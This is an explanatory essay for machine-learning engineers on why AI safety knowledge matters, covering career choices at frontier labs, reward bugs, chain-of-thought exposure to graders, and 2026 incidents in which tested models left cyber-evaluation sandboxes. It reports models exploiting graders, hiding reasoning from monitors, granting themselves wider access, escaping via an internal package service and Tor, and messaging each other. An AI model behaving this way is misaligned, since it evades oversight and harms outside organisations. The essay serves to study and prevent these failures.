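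The engineer has the most control over how her method is used and who learns about it. She could publish everything, share the method with a few safety researchers, or keep it inside the company. Secrecy slows its spread, but her own company will still use it to train stronger models. Expert 6 warns that such precautions can break down easily and can reduce the benefits for alignment. Expert 3 adds that teams often promise to become secretive when it matters, but publish enough in the meantime for others to follow them.

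Expert 6 concludes that publishing this kind of work is probably harmful overall, though not obviously so, and advises against such work unless it clearly benefits alignment or comes with careful precautions, even when it would help one's career. The engineer should therefore keep her method private unless she can name a specific benefit to safety research. She should treat this view as tentative, because it could change if she learned that rivals already had the method and alignment researchers badly needed it.

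Safety knowledge has left her uncertain, but it has changed what she would do by default. Researchers normally publish good results, and their reputations depend on publishing. Safety knowledge can also spare people needless worry. Expert 6 thinks that applying machine learning to an ordinary problem deserves much less scrutiny, and tells students not to worry at all, because the vast majority of student projects don't end up mattering much.

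### Why a job with little safety content can require more understanding

In the first version of the career review, from June 2023, 80,000 Hours says that people suited to working at a leading AI company should have an excellent understanding of the risks from future AI systems and, for some roles, be comfortable making quick and morally ambiguous decisions. It asks this of people in communications and policy as well as research, and does not limit it to safety teams. This seems odd given that most of the job adverts in the previous section required no safety knowledge, even for work on safety.

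An advert describes what an employer needs to get the work done, while the review describes what a person needs to judge whether the work does good. The backend engineer at Apollo Research can largely leave that judgement to the researchers she works with, but an engineer who joins a pre-training team at a large AI company would find that harder. Pre-training is the first and largest stage of training, in which a language model learns from huge quantities of text. Her colleagues can tell her whether her code improves the model, but she also needs to know whether improving it is a good thing. That depends on how dangerous the next models will be, what the company plans to do about the danger, and how rivals will respond.

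In its 2024 update, 80,000 Hours says that people whose jobs directly target catastrophic risks can do good even at a company that makes the world more dangerous overall. It thinks the vast majority of jobs at frontier AI companies (those with the most capable models) mainly help the company succeed and speed up AI progress. Larger models probably contribute most to that speedup, it says. Work after pre-training, such as building applications, probably contributes less, although good products attract investment that can pay for bigger models later. Two engineers with the same skills and job title could therefore have quite different effects.

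This is less reassuring than the guide for software engineers, whose experts expected most non-safety projects to be harmless. Both could be right, because the guide covers the whole field and the review covers only the few companies that are furthest ahead. 80,000 Hours also became more worried about those companies between 2023 and 2024. In the first version, it said that many junior capabilities roles would not be harmful, even though it thought advancing capabilities broadly was probably harmful.

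The pre-training engineer could ask someone else to judge for her, as a research contributor relies on a research lead. But her managers and colleagues mostly joined because they believe in the company, so they include few of its fiercest critics. If she picks an adviser without understanding why supporters and critics disagree, her choice largely determines the answer she gets. To do better, she needs to understand the main arguments well enough to notice when an adviser skips one, but she doesn't need to become a safety researcher.

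### The case for refusing such jobs, and the replies

People who would refuse all capabilities jobs argue that nobody has a plan for making AGI safe, so nobody should help build it. A common reply is that many people apply for these jobs, so if one careful engineer refuses, the company will hire someone else. 80,000 Hours considers this reply weak because a company that makes an offer probably thinks the candidate will do the work better than the next person on its list, and if the work is harmful, a better engineer will do more harm. High salaries and fast hiring also suggest that these companies are short of good people. Most people also think it is wrong to do something harmful even if someone else would have done it.

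Expert 8 gives a better version of the reply, which is that one person's contribution is tiny. About 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, in 2021, so one more would increase the field by 1/6,000. Expert 8 thinks one more concerned person in the field would likely benefit safety by much more than that. But the 1/6,000 figure is only right if all researchers contribute equally, and Expert 9 thinks a few of them do a large share of the work. An engineer who trains the largest models at a leading company probably speeds up AGI more than an average conference author does. The argument is much stronger for a student or someone in an ordinary machine learning job.

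Another reply is that delay could be dangerous. Computer chips might keep getting better and more plentiful while AI research slowed down. Companies could then use all of them at once when research resumed, making progress very sudden. 80,000 Hours takes this possibility seriously. But the argument assumes that chip makers would expand just as fast if AI companies bought less from them, which seems doubtful.

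The most important reply is that somebody will build AGI, so it should be somebody careful. Expert 9 regards this as an excuse and calls those who act on it extremely irresponsible. 80,000 Hours is more sympathetic, but points out that the argument only works if a particularly responsible company exists. Expert 9 recommends looking at the particular team, because some companies that talk a lot about safety have large teams that accelerate capabilities, and some companies that critics dislike have teams that care about alignment.

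Refusing also has a drawback. If everyone who worries about AI refuses to work on the most capable models, the people who build them will be those who worry least. Expert 8 thinks much of safety researchers' value comes from their influence on the norms around them. Expert 3 replies that refusals influence people too, and that a worried person who takes the job weakens the message of those who turned it down. Which effect is larger probably depends on seniority. Expert 4 would support taking a very senior capabilities role to lobby for safety, but would oppose taking a junior one for that purpose.

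The case for refusing a job is strongest where the work directly speeds up development of the most capable models and other companies can copy it. It is weaker for jobs further from that work, and weakest for jobs that directly reduce a risk. 80,000 Hours similarly thinks it reasonable to avoid work that mainly speeds up progress towards transformative AI while nobody knows how to build it safely, but allows that this consideration isn't always decisive.

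### Objecting or leaving

Staff at AI companies acted publicly on such judgements in July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into another company's systems. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that employees published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI development if necessary, but did not ask any company to slow down now. Their main concern was that AI systems might soon design their own successors faster than people could understand or control them.

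akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the list of signatories on the day of publication. It had 1,134 entries, 267 of them anonymous, and nearly half were from Anthropic. By early August there were 1,324, according to Willison (2026). A rough count by Andrew Trask, which thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces, put the share of staff who had signed at 9.8% at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind. The count relies on LinkedIn for the number of employees, and people may not have signed for many reasons, including never having heard of the statement.

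Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it, so signing was not a revolt and required little courage at either company. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* pointed out that the signatories also disagreed with each other. Danny Sawyer of Google thought a careless attempt to slow AI down could do more harm than good, and signed so that any attempt would at least be well planned. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the pace was dangerous yet. David Clyde, who works on pre-training at OpenAI, feared every future he could foresee without a negotiated slowdown soon.

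Geoff Penington, also at OpenAI, was in a similar position to the engineer with the cheaper training method. He wrote that he used to wish big improvements in training were easier to find, and now rather wished they were harder to find. He signed, but did not say he would stop looking for improvements.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, complained that the statement was too soft. He thought the phrase "address emerging risks" would make most readers think of models breaking out of their test environments, while some signatories meant the replacement of humanity. thezvi thought the ambiguity was deliberate and sensible, because it let more people sign. An employee would have needed to know the basics of AI safety to understand the range of things her colleagues might mean by the phrase.

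Six weeks later one of the signatories, Jacob Coxon, resigned and announced that he was leaving the industry after three years of pre-training research at OpenAI and Anthropic. He also called on other staff to rethink their work (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reports that he considered the companies' safety work inadequate for the pressure they were under, though he did not claim it was fake. He said that researchers could see the hazards clearly but carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped.

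Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and had also signed, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger. According to Fortune (2026), he put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10% and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Hubinger stayed and Coxon left, although the two men seem to have had similar knowledge and fears. But their jobs differed, and under 80,000 Hours' advice it would be consistent for someone who improves pre-training to leave and someone who studies alignment to stay.

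Engineers don't need safety knowledge for every objection; they can oppose mass surveillance, for example, without having heard of misalignment. In 2026, nearly a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI signed a different open letter urging their companies to resist pressure from the US military to loosen restrictions on how it could use AI. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* describes the dispute, in which Anthropic had refused to let its technology be used for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

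80,000 Hours' more recent advice, *What should you do next?*, covers using influence as well as choosing jobs. It tells people at frontier AI companies that they have rare expertise and influence that may soon disappear. It gives the examples of OpenAI employees whose concerns about the company's political activities led to clarifications and commitments, and of Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and founded a group that forecasts the future of AI. These successes were chosen to encourage readers, so they don't show how often objecting works. Expert 10 had suggested spending at least 95% of working time on doing the job well and the rest on questioning what the company is doing, because criticism carries more weight from a strong performer.

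### If well-informed people disagree, what does knowledge add?

Anthropic's founders worried about AI and decided to build it. The seven of them left OpenAI in 2021, partly because of differences over safety, and their company now makes some of the world's most capable models. OpenAI has also had a stated mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. These founders knew far more than the safety basics. Expert 9 presumably does too, but thinks people who speed up AI for such reasons are behaving irresponsibly.

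This weakens 80,000 Hours' claim more than ordinary disagreement among experts would, because the founders would not have started a company to deal with AI risk if they had never heard of it. If Expert 3 is right, learning about the danger led some very able people to bring it closer. The founders believe Anthropic's example made other companies more careful, and 80,000 Hours thinks that Anthropic's 2023 policy for handling dangerous capabilities influenced OpenAI and Google DeepMind to create similar ones. Whether Anthropic has done more good than harm depends on what would have happened over the last five years without it, which nobody can observe.

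The two sides disagree mostly in their forecasts of whether researchers can solve alignment by experimenting on stronger models, and whether rivals would slow down if the careful companies did. An introductory course can explain why these questions matter, but it can't answer them.

An engineer's views can also change for bad reasons, which Expert 4 calls value drift. Expert 4 imagines someone who joins an AI company to learn, makes friends among the researchers, comes to admire the systems, and ends up believing that people exaggerate the risk. She never hears an argument that would have convinced her at the start. Expert 1 has noticed that people at capabilities-focused companies tend to think alignment will be fairly easy, and suspects that this is partly due to wishful thinking and conformity. However, people who already think alignment is easy may be more willing to take such jobs, and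 some may have learned something there that outsiders don't know.

Incentives can also affect what people do without changing what they believe. Coxon complained that his colleagues believed in the danger and carried on. Pay at these companies often rewards people for staying, and knowing more about AI safety doesn't reduce what they would lose by leaving. Until May 2024, OpenAI also used financial pressure to get departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it. Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested.

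Safety knowledge is still useful, partly because the experts disagree less about some particular choices than about capabilities work in general. Expert 5 is among the most opposed to capabilities work and Expert 1 is fairly open to it, but both object to creating excitement about capabilities. Experts 3, 5 and 6 think publishing methods that bring AGI closer is usually harmful. An engineer who knows the basics can recognise and avoid these cases in her own work without first deciding who is right about capabilities work in general.

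Safety knowledge can also help her notice if her judgment drifts. Before she starts a job, she could write down why she thinks it will do more good than harm, and what would make her leave. She might write that she'll stay while the company delays models that fail its safety tests. If she later changes her mind, she can check whether she has a new argument or has only got used to working there. She would need to know the safety basics to write anything specific enough to check. Expert 4 also recommends keeping friends who worry about AI risk and continuing to read about it, and Expert 10 recommends never becoming so dependent on the job, financially or psychologically, that leaving would be too hard.

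## How can an error in training code cause harm that nobody intended?

An engineer who has chosen a worthwhile project can still do harm through a mistake in its code. A mistake in reinforcement learning code can make a program crash or give wrong answers, as in most software, but it can also teach a model behaviour that nobody meant to reward.

### The reversed reward of 2019

A bug at OpenAI shows how this can happen. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) describes training GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, to continue book passages in a positive and happy way. People read an excerpt with four possible continuations and chose the happiest. About 5,000 such choices were enough to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which continuation people would prefer. Its score then served as the reward for GPT-2.

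Rewarding happiness alone ruined the writing. In a trial with no protection against this, GPT-2 produced strings such as "easily easily easily!" The team therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the original model:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

Here x is the excerpt, y is a continuation, and r is the reward model's score. The probability that the model in training would write y is π, and the probability that the original model would is ρ. If the two are equal, their ratio is 1, the logarithm is 0 and there is no penalty. The number β sets how heavily the penalty counts.

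Suppose β is 0.1 and GPT-2 could write any of three continuations. The first is cheerful and the second is sexually explicit. The model in training is about 150 times as likely to write either of these as the original model was, and the logarithm of that ratio is 5. The third is gibberish, and the logarithm of its ratio is 60. The continuations were 24 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), so the logarithm would reach 60 if each token had become about 12 times as likely. The table uses these invented numbers to compare the correct reward with two ways of reversing it.

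| Continuation | Score (r) | Drift (the logarithm) | Correct reward: r − 0.1 × drift | Whole reward reversed: −r + 0.1 × drift | Effect of the bug: −r − 0.1 × drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful | 2 | 5 | 1.5 | −1.5 | −2.5 |
| Sexually explicit | −3 | 5 | −3.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Gibberish | −1 | 60 | −7 | 7 | −5 |

With the correct reward, the cheerful continuation scores highest. While reorganising the code, the team introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. That alone would have turned the penalty into a bonus for drifting, and GPT-2 would have learned to write gibberish. But the bug also reversed the sign of the penalty itself, which cancelled out the first reversal for the penalty. The model therefore still had to write natural English, but it earned reward for whatever people liked least. Ziegler and colleagues describe the bug's effects but not the faulty code, so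 the last column is a reconstruction.

The team had told raters to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive text as strongly negative and never to choose it, even if it was cheerful. This sensible precaution gave such text the lowest scores, which the bug turned into the highest rewards. GPT-2 quickly learned to write only sexually explicit text, however innocent the excerpt. The researchers were asleep during training and noticed only when it had finished.

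GPT-2 was a weak model and the team did not release this version, so the bug did little harm. The bug is still a useful warning because the model did the wrong thing competently.

Knowing more about AI safety would probably not have prevented the bug. Daniel Ziegler worked on the project with Paul Christiano, Geoffrey Irving and Dario Amodei, who already knew the field well, and their paper presents the work as a step towards safer AI. A simple software test could have caught the mistake before training began, by giving the reward code a cheerful continuation and an offensive one and checking that the cheerful one received a higher reward.

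A better process could also have limited the damage. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) suggests something like Toyota's Andon cord, which any worker can pull to stop the production line. With a similar mechanism, any rater could have stopped the training while the researchers slept. Raters don't need to know anything about machine learning to see that something is wrong when a request for happy stories produces pornography.

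### Why a grader should not see the model's reasoning

Anyone who read the 2019 model's output could tell that something had gone wrong. An error that lets a grader see a model's chain of thought is much harder to notice, because the model may seem to be improving.

Chains of thought have proved useful for catching misbehaviour. OpenAI gave a monitor access to the reasoning, actions and outputs of a model solving programming tasks, and the monitor was very good at flagging attempts to subvert the tests. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), monitoring the reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. But this only works if the reasoning remains a reasonably accurate record of the model's thinking, and changes in training may affect that.

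Suppose a model makes two attempts to repair the login bug from the first section. Both times, it finds a later version of the website's code and copies the repair, but its chain of thought mentions the copying only in the first attempt. A language model grades the quality of the repair, and because of a mistake in the environment's code, it also receives the chain of thought. The grader gives the first attempt 0.3, because the reasoning describes cheating, and the second 0.9.

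Training then favours the second attempt, including its silence about the copying. After many such comparisons, the model may still copy repairs but rarely mention it, or it may stop copying, as an engineer would hope. Neither the scores nor the chain of thought can show which has happened, because in both cases the scores rise and the reasoning looks innocent. The reasoning has become weaker evidence of what the model is doing, even if the model is behaving well.

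How much this matters depends on the grader. The extra text won't change the reward if the grader is a program that only tries to log in with an empty password. A language model may react to anything it reads, even if it is told to grade only the quality of the repair.

An engineer who doesn't know about this effect sees the chain of thought as just another field in the grader's input, and including it doesn't cause an error message. She might even add it on purpose, because a grader that reads the reasoning will catch more cheating at first. To see the problem, she needs the machine learning skill to understand how reinforcement learning works. She also needs to know that other people rely on the chain of thought to notice trouble, which is basic safety knowledge.

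### Anthropic's repeated exposures

Anthropic already had a policy of not training on its models' reasoning. In December 2025, it revised its published report on Claude Opus 4.5 to clarify that it had continued to refrain from training on the model's chain of thought (Anthropic, 2025).

In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had given reward code access to the model's chains of thought in about 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes (attempts at a task) for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had given this model only to selected partners, largely because it was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. The error affected office tasks, tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen, and a small set of science and mathematics environments. In some cases the reward code included models trained to predict preferences, whose scores could depend on the reasoning.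 The same error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to reduce the risks from AI systems that may be misaligned, describes two earlier exposures in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (CoT is short for chain of thought). In one, a separate technical error exposed less than 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training. In the other, chains of thought were visible in training Claude Opus 4, apparently because Anthropic had not been clear about whether it wanted to avoid this.

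#### How much damage it did

Anthropic does not know how much the larger error changed Mythos Preview. It thinks the error could plausibly have affected the model's ability to reason without writing its thoughts down, or to keep a secret while working. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the model's reasoning as generally readable and a good guide to its actions, but warns that the error could have influenced how the model uses that reasoning.

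Some of Anthropic's tests are reassuring. When researchers replaced the model's written reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, the model solved the problems just as well. If the exact wording had contained hidden information that the model was using, the paraphrase should have removed it and made the answers worse. But the test covers only mathematics and only one way reasoning can mislead. A model could also write clear reasoning that leaves out something important.

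A more worrying result comes from a test of whether a model can complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing. In cases with long chains of thought, the success rate rose from about 0% for earlier models to about 3.8% for Mythos Preview. The rate is still low, and Anthropic has moderate confidence that its monitoring will be reliable in most situations. Mythos Preview is also more capable in general, so the training error may not have caused the increase.

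The error could also affect later models. Anthropic begins training a new model's reasoning on examples from older models, and Redwood Research points out that the new model could partly inherit their tendency to leave things out. Correcting the grader's input for the next model would not remove that tendency.

Redwood also thinks the incidents have made it harder to tell how well aligned current models are. If a model misbehaves and its reasoning looks innocent, researchers may wrongly conclude that it made an honest mistake. However, Redwood does not think the incidents are typical of Anthropic's safety work, because Anthropic did not rely much on chains of thought when it argued that the risk was low. Redwood expects such mistakes to matter far more as models become more dangerous and as developers delegate more work to AI systems that may be careless themselves.

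#### Whether anyone could have caught it

Redwood guesses at the cause, in what it calls wild speculation. Many groups at Anthropic may build training environments in parallel, any group could expose the reasoning by mistake, and perhaps nobody was responsible for checking all the environments.

Redwood suggests that someone could have read 100 random examples of what the graders received. If 8% of all examples contained a chain of thought, the chance of missing every one would be 0.92^100, or about 0.02%, so the reader would almost certainly have seen at least one. But to recognize the mistake, she would have needed to know that the reasoning wasn't supposed to be there. Redwood makes this a condition of its estimate, and suspects that poor communication may have been part of the problem. A reader who had been told only that the inputs should be complete might have approved all 100.

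The same audit would have been nearly useless against the smaller error. If 0.01% of examples were affected, a random sample of 100 would have about a 1% chance of including one, and raising that chance to 95% would take a sample of roughly 30,000. For rare errors, a better method is to change only the chain of thought in a finished attempt and run the grader again. If the score changes by more than it normally varies from run to run, the grader is probably reading the reasoning. A program can run this test on a huge number of attempts.

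Redwood estimates that noticing the larger error in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 should have taken one person a few hours, and that a fairly reliable process for catching faulty environments before training would take a couple of person-weeks. These estimates are probably too low, because Redwood knew which mistake it was looking for, whereas an auditor at Anthropic would have had to consider many possible mistakes. Still, even ten times as much work would be a small amount for a company that trains some of the most capable models in the world.

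The exposures had different causes, so more knowledge would not have helped equally with each. In the case of Opus 4, Anthropic's own priorities were apparently unclear, and an engineer who understood the danger could have raised the question but not settled it alone. For the two technical errors, the kind of knowledge that would have helped depends on what the engineers who wrote the code already knew, which Anthropic has not explained in its account of the larger error. An engineer who had never heard of the problem could have included the field deliberately, and safety basics would have helped there. But even an engineer who knew all about the problem could have used a shared function that passed on the whole transcript, without realising that this included the reasoning. Detailed knowledge of the code would have helped in that case. An automatic check would have helped in both, but somebody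 at the company had to understand the danger before anyone would think of building one.

### What OpenAI found when it searched

In the same critique of Anthropic, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently not letting graders see its models' reasoning. OpenAI later built a system to detect automatically when graders had seen a model's chain of thought, scanned past training runs with it, and found that this had happened in some of them. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* describes the findings, which OpenAI had shared with Redwood before publication. Even well-informed outsiders had thought OpenAI's training was more careful than it was, and OpenAI itself learned of the problem only by searching for it.

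The affected grader had been used in 1.5% of attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI concluded that the exposure was unlikely to have much reduced people's ability to monitor its models. It found no easily measured difference between graders' rewards with and without access to the reasoning. Its score for how much the chain of thought helps a monitor also stayed fairly constant during the affected parts of training. OpenAI reran training for another model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found the score unaffected, but it did not do the same for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

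OpenAI also ran experiments in which it deliberately let graders see the reasoning. The properties it measured, such as how confident the reasoning sounded, did not change much. In all but one of these experiments, graders saw the reasoning from more attempts than they had during the training of any released model.

Redwood mostly agreed with OpenAI. It wrote that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have felt on learning about the exposure. In particular, the results made it unlikely that the graders' access had a large and easily measured effect.

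Redwood's main objection is that a very small effect on rewards could still change how a model reasons. It imagines a model that mentions a desire for power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and a grader that lowers the score only for those. The grader would then lower the score for 15 in every million attempts (0.015 × 0.001 = 0.000015). Redwood's own figure is ten times as high, apparently because of an arithmetic error. Over a long training run, the model might learn to stop mentioning this desire, while the rest of its reasoning and OpenAI's monitoring score stayed the same.

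The total amount of training therefore matters a lot, and OpenAI treats it as commercially sensitive. Redwood guesses that the run may have involved ten trillion tokens. If 1.5% of these were in affected attempts, and the exposure changed the grader's verdict on 1% of those, the changed verdicts would still cover 1.5 billion tokens. OpenAI's experiments might not settle the question, because a model could learn to leave out rare but alarming remarks faster than it learns to sound more confident.

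Redwood estimated a roughly 3% chance that the exposure had made the models suppress signs of power-seeking or something similarly concerning. OpenAI staff told Redwood that they thought its imagined case was unlikely, but they could not share their reasons. Redwood found the evidence quite good if OpenAI had reported it fairly, but not convincing to someone who suspected the company of leaving out bad news.

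Redwood also argued against focusing too narrowly on this one mistake. Training a model to give acceptable answers can change its chain of thought even if the grader never sees that reasoning, because habits from the answers can spread to it. New models can also learn from the outputs of older, flawed ones. Redwood thinks either effect could plausibly matter more than the small amount of accidental exposure at OpenAI.

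Simple rules have limits. An engineer who has learned only that graders must not see the reasoning will avoid one mistake. If she also understands why, she can ask whether some other change to training might make the reasoning less reliable. She won't always be able to answer, but she can take the question to a researcher. OpenAI's scan catches the mistake it was built for better than any engineer's memory would, but it can't detect others.

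### When the code works but the grader is careless

A model can also learn the wrong behaviour when the code works as intended. In the same 2019 project, Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write summaries. They told raters to penalise inaccuracy but said nothing about copying. The model learned to copy whole sentences, 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Raters preferred its summaries to human-written ones in 96% of cases for Reddit and 84% for news, although the researchers thought the human summaries were better. Some raters were probably just checking for copied sentences, because that was a quick way to confirm that a summary was accurate.

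Copied summaries are fairly harmless, but the same kind of weakness is more serious when a model works with code. OpenAI found that one model had discovered two ways of cheating that affected nearly all of its training environments. An engineer might see this as only a waste of computing power.

A November 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic suggests that the damage can spread further. They made sure that models knew about weaknesses in the graders of some coding tasks, then trained the models on those tasks with reinforcement learning. Models that learned to exploit the weaknesses also began to misbehave in situations unrelated to passing tests. Anthropic calls this emergent misalignment, meaning that a model rewarded for one kind of bad behaviour, which may be narrow and fairly harmless, generalises to different and possibly more dangerous kinds.

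One remedy is to stop the cheating by repairing the grader. Another, called inoculation prompting, is to tell the model during training that exploiting the grader is allowed. A model that has permission to cheat isn't disobeying when it cheats, so it seems less likely to learn that breaking rules is rewarded in general. It may still learn to cheat on tests. Anthropic uses the method as a backup, in case its other precautions fail to prevent bad behaviour.

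Telling a model not to cheat may not be enough. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK's AI Security Institute, repeated part of the study with openly available models. They told the models about weaknesses in a coding environment and asked them not to exploit these. The models learned to exploit them anyway, because they were still rewarded for it.

In follow-up experiments, they also compared a run that penalised the model for drifting from its original version, as in OpenAI's 2019 formula, with one that did not. Both models learned to cheat, but the chain of thought matched the model's actions only in the run without the penalty. The penalty may have kept the reasoning close to what the original model would have written, while the reward changed the model's actions. The comparison covers only two runs and is preliminary. If it holds up, an engineer could make a model's reasoning less trustworthy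 by turning on a standard setting meant to keep training stable.

It is less clear whether emergent misalignment is a serious danger in ordinary training. MacDiarmid and colleagues set out to produce misaligned models, and Anthropic has not found that small changes to its normal training easily produce subtle misalignment or a consistent set of bad aims. But the study used models from the Claude Sonnet 4 generation, and Anthropic warns that the findings may not apply to Mythos Preview, which is much more capable.

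Mythos Preview provides some evidence from real use. Staff at Anthropic recorded a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions, in which the model took reckless steps to finish a task. During training, the model had sometimes given itself wider access when something blocked it, and some similar behaviour had earned reward by exploiting weak graders. Anthropic thinks this and errors in how it built the environments may have contributed to the incidents. But it puts more weight on the training having included too few situations that taught the model to hold back, so the incidents are consistent with the study's warning but don't confirm it.

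Finding and fixing a weak grader mostly takes knowledge of that grader and the task. Someone who has never heard of emergent misalignment can notice that a model is opening a later version of the code, and can remove the file. Anthropic also reviews its environments before training. For Mythos Preview, this review caught many faults but not all of them.

The safety basics are more useful for deciding how urgent a repair is. Suppose an engineer finds on the day before a training run that a model can cheat in one of its 200 environments. If the cheating would only waste some training, she might reasonably leave the environment in and repair it later. If it could make the model less trustworthy elsewhere, she should take the environment out, since losing one will barely affect the run. She can remove it in either case, but she is much more likely to do so if she knows that the damage might spread.

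## What did people miss when AI tests reached real systems in 2026?

An engineer who builds an AI test has to keep the model's actions inside the test as well as grade them correctly. In July 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) each discovered that models being tested had acted against real people or organisations outside the test. All three had been running cyber evaluations, which measure how well a model can break into computers. The model typically has to find secret information, called a flag, on a practice network.

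All three had also switched off some of the safeguards in the public versions of these models, such as filters that block hacking. They had a good reason, because a filter that stops a model halfway through a test also hides what the model could do for someone who got round the filter. But switching the filters off left the test environment as the main protection for everyone outside it. Anthropic says in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what happened. OpenAI claims in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that the guardrails it uses in production would have detected its own incident as unsafe. Staff could perhaps have let the filters raise an alarm without blocking anything. The models would have behaved the same way, so the test should have measured their abilities just as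 well.

### Anthropic's open connection

Irregular, an outside company, built the practice networks in which Anthropic's models ran. Anthropic told the models in their instructions that they had no internet access, but nobody had checked this properly, and a misconfiguration had left a connection open. Anthropic attributes the error to a misunderstanding between the two companies and says that neither knew about the connection.

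Anyone with access to a practice machine could have tried to open a public web page from it. This test is quick and takes no knowledge of AI safety, but someone has to repeat it for every scenario, since one closed network doesn't show that the next is closed. Anthropic explains that there seemed to be little reason to run it because a network full of fictional companies can look low-risk when nothing inside it is real. An engineer who expected a determined model to search for its flag in unexpected places would have worried more about what was outside the network.

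Someone also has to be responsible for the check. Anthropic has said it is approaching the repairs as if it alone were responsible, but that doesn't establish who was responsible at the time. In August, US Representative Greg Casar (2026) asked whether anyone at either company had noticed odd activity in the test environments. According to Casar, Anthropic's reply did not address the question. He repeated it in a letter on 2 September and also asked who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing the network logs.

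Anthropic's records contained evidence that models had broken into real systems during tests. Each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, long enough for a person or a monitoring program to step in. But Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts after the runs had finished, as it acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). When it later reviewed 141,006 runs, it found break-ins in six. A random 1% sample would have had only about a 6% chance of including any of them (1 − 0.99^6). Network logs would have been much easier to check. A closed network should have no outside traffic, so a single connection to a public address shows that the network isn't closed, whatever the model was doing.

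Anthropic began looking on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own incident. It found suspicious transcripts and stopped all its cyber evaluations that day, before it knew what had happened. By the next day it had identified three incidents affecting three organisations. The two organisations it could reach had noticed nothing. The earliest incident dated from April, so it had gone undetected for about three months, even though it took only about a day to find.

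Casar's letter also asked whether Anthropic could now confirm that there were no other incidents. A week later, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January. Its first search, which relied on AI agents, had missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff found them in August, at least six months after the incident, while gathering material for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

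In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models' chains of thought kept describing the real internet as a simulation. It withdrew that interpretation in September. It now thinks the models' reasoning was biased towards concluding that the internet was simulated, despite considerable evidence against it, and that it shouldn't have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on their own statements. One type of monitor that Anthropic tested afterwards made a similar mistake. The chain of thought of Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most worrying incident, misled it into concluding that no real harm was occurring. A log of network connections would not have depended on the model's reasoning. Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the networks had been closed as intended.

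### Deliberate access at the AI Security Institute

AISI deliberately gave the models internet access so that they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a capable human attacker. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a sandbox that worked as its designers wanted, in that no model tried to break out into AISI's other systems. But the sandbox did little to limit what a model could do to other people on the internet.

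Nobody had told the models what they must not do online, as the law firm Pinsent Masons notes in its summary of AISI's technical report. AISI explains that it had not previously been clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions. Assuming they didn't was fairly reasonable for earlier models, but it meant the tests relied partly on the models' own restraint to keep them within bounds.

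AISI made the decision itself, so there was no misunderstanding with an outside partner. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. It already used finer network controls in all its other evaluations, so its staff knew how to build them. They needed to notice that the earlier judgement no longer suited the models they were testing.

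OpenAI publicly disclosed its incident on 21 July, and the behaviour that AISI later reported took place between 25 and 28 July. Despite this reminder, AISI ran its test with the internet open. It had little time to redesign the test, but four days was long enough to pause it.

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The evaluation team began reviewing the model's activity within minutes and ended every run within an hour of the alert. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation while it ran, but the use of Tor happened to stand out. Dedicated monitoring would have been harder to build than an alarm for Anthropic's networks, because AISI expected outside traffic and would have had to separate harmless downloads from everything else.

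AISI found no evidence of resulting real-world harm. But it acknowledges that several cases came close to causing harm, and that alert people, rather than a technical barrier, prevented it.

### OpenAI's missed warnings

OpenAI thought its sandboxes were closed except for a connection to Artifactory, an internal service from which models could install software packages. Artifactory had its own internet connection to fetch those packages, and models found ways to reach the internet through it. They also used it to leave messages for each other, although they were supposed to work separately. An engineer who tried to open a web page from inside the sandbox might well have failed and concluded that the sandbox was secure. To find the weakness, an engineer had to ask what each permitted connection could itself reach, which is a standard question in computer security.

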